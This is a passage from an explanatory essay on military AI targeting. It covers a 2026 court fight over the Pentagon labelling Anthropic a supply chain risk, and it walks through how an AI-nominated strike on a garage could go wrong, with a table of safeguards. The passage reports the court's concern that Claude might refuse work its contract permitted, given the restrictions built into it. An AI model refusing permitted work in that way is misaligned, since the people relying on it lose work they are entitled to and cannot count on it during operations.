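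The programme was cheap by military standards, at about $80 million a year across all commands, including $7 million for the centre. Nobody knows how many lives it saved. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to evaluate the plan's effect, but the Pentagon declined. The best evidence for the programme is the judgement of commanders who used it and wanted to keep it. They had some reason to defend their own staff, but they were contradicting a new defence secretary who openly opposed it.

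### Whether suppliers can set conditions

If a military won't limit its own use of AI, a company that supplies the models might try to limit it through its contract terms. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions because it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, President Trump and Hegseth accused it of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then began removing Claude from its systems.

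A federal judge in California ruled in the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a supply-chain-risk designation made under a different rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the contract allowed, because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

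The ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. A supplier that insists on limits may therefore lose much more than its own contract. Another supplier can also take its place, as Palantir did when Google left Project Maven. Suppliers can still refuse to sell, but on this evidence one company acting alone can't set lasting conditions for a government that is willing to exclude it.

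A reasonable argument for that outcome is that a commander needs to know that software won't stop working during an operation, and that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. The argument is weaker where the government's own rules leave the matter open.

Even a victory for Anthropic would have done little for the people above the garage, because its weapons limit concerned autonomous weapons and an officer approves the strike on the garage. Claude reportedly helped flag targets in Iran while people made the decisions.

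### One nomination with three possible errors

Suppose software nominates a garage in a crowded district as a target, and the local commander can approve any strike expected to kill fewer than ten civilians. The nomination could be wrong in at least three ways. The rocket crew may have left seven months ago. The software may have identified a mechanic as a fighter because he uses a phone that a fighter gave him. Or the garage may hold rockets, but staff who counted the people upstairs by their phones may have found eight and missed five small children.

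| Measure | Stale file | Misidentified mechanic | Undercounted flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by higher rank | No, if the file is the only evidence | No, for the same reason | No, because eight is below the limit |
| Independent second source | Yes, if it is recent | Yes, if the source knows him | Yes, if the source knows the families |
| File that locks after six months | Yes | Only if phone records expire too | Only if the count expires too |
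| Longer review or a daily cap | Only if newer evidence is available | Only if staff can check who has the phone | Only if someone questions the method |
| Judgement before the software's | Perhaps, if video shows repairs | Unlikely | Perhaps, if the analyst makes a separate count |
| Practice on wrong recommendations | Helps if newer evidence is available | Helps if staff have practised on reused phones | Helps if staff have practised on bad counts |
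| Log | Only after the strike | Only after the strike | Only after the strike |
| Casualty threshold of ten | No | No | No, because of the undercount |
| Ban on AI nominations in towns | Not if analysts use the same file | Yes, if it covers phone matching | Only if staff count another way |

The mechanic is the hardest to protect. In Wolf's stages, the software may have classified the fighter correctly and erred only in locating him. A reviewer could study the fighter's file for an hour and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is about who now carries the phone. To discover it, the reviewer would need a recent photograph, a voice recording or a neighbour's account.

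Requiring a second source is the only measure that could catch all three errors before the strike without banning anything, but it is also the measure a force is least likely to be able to meet in an enemy district. The other measures can partly make up for the missing source. When a file expires, someone has to order new video. An analyst who has to record a judgement before seeing the label is more likely to count the men unloading tyres as evidence. The analyst might then ask for a list of the families upstairs, which an aid agency or a former resident may be able to provide.

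This could take a day. The force can spare a day for a building it has watched for weeks, but not if men are loading rockets onto a truck in the yard. In that case, the video would show that the file was current, but it wouldn't show the five children upstairs.
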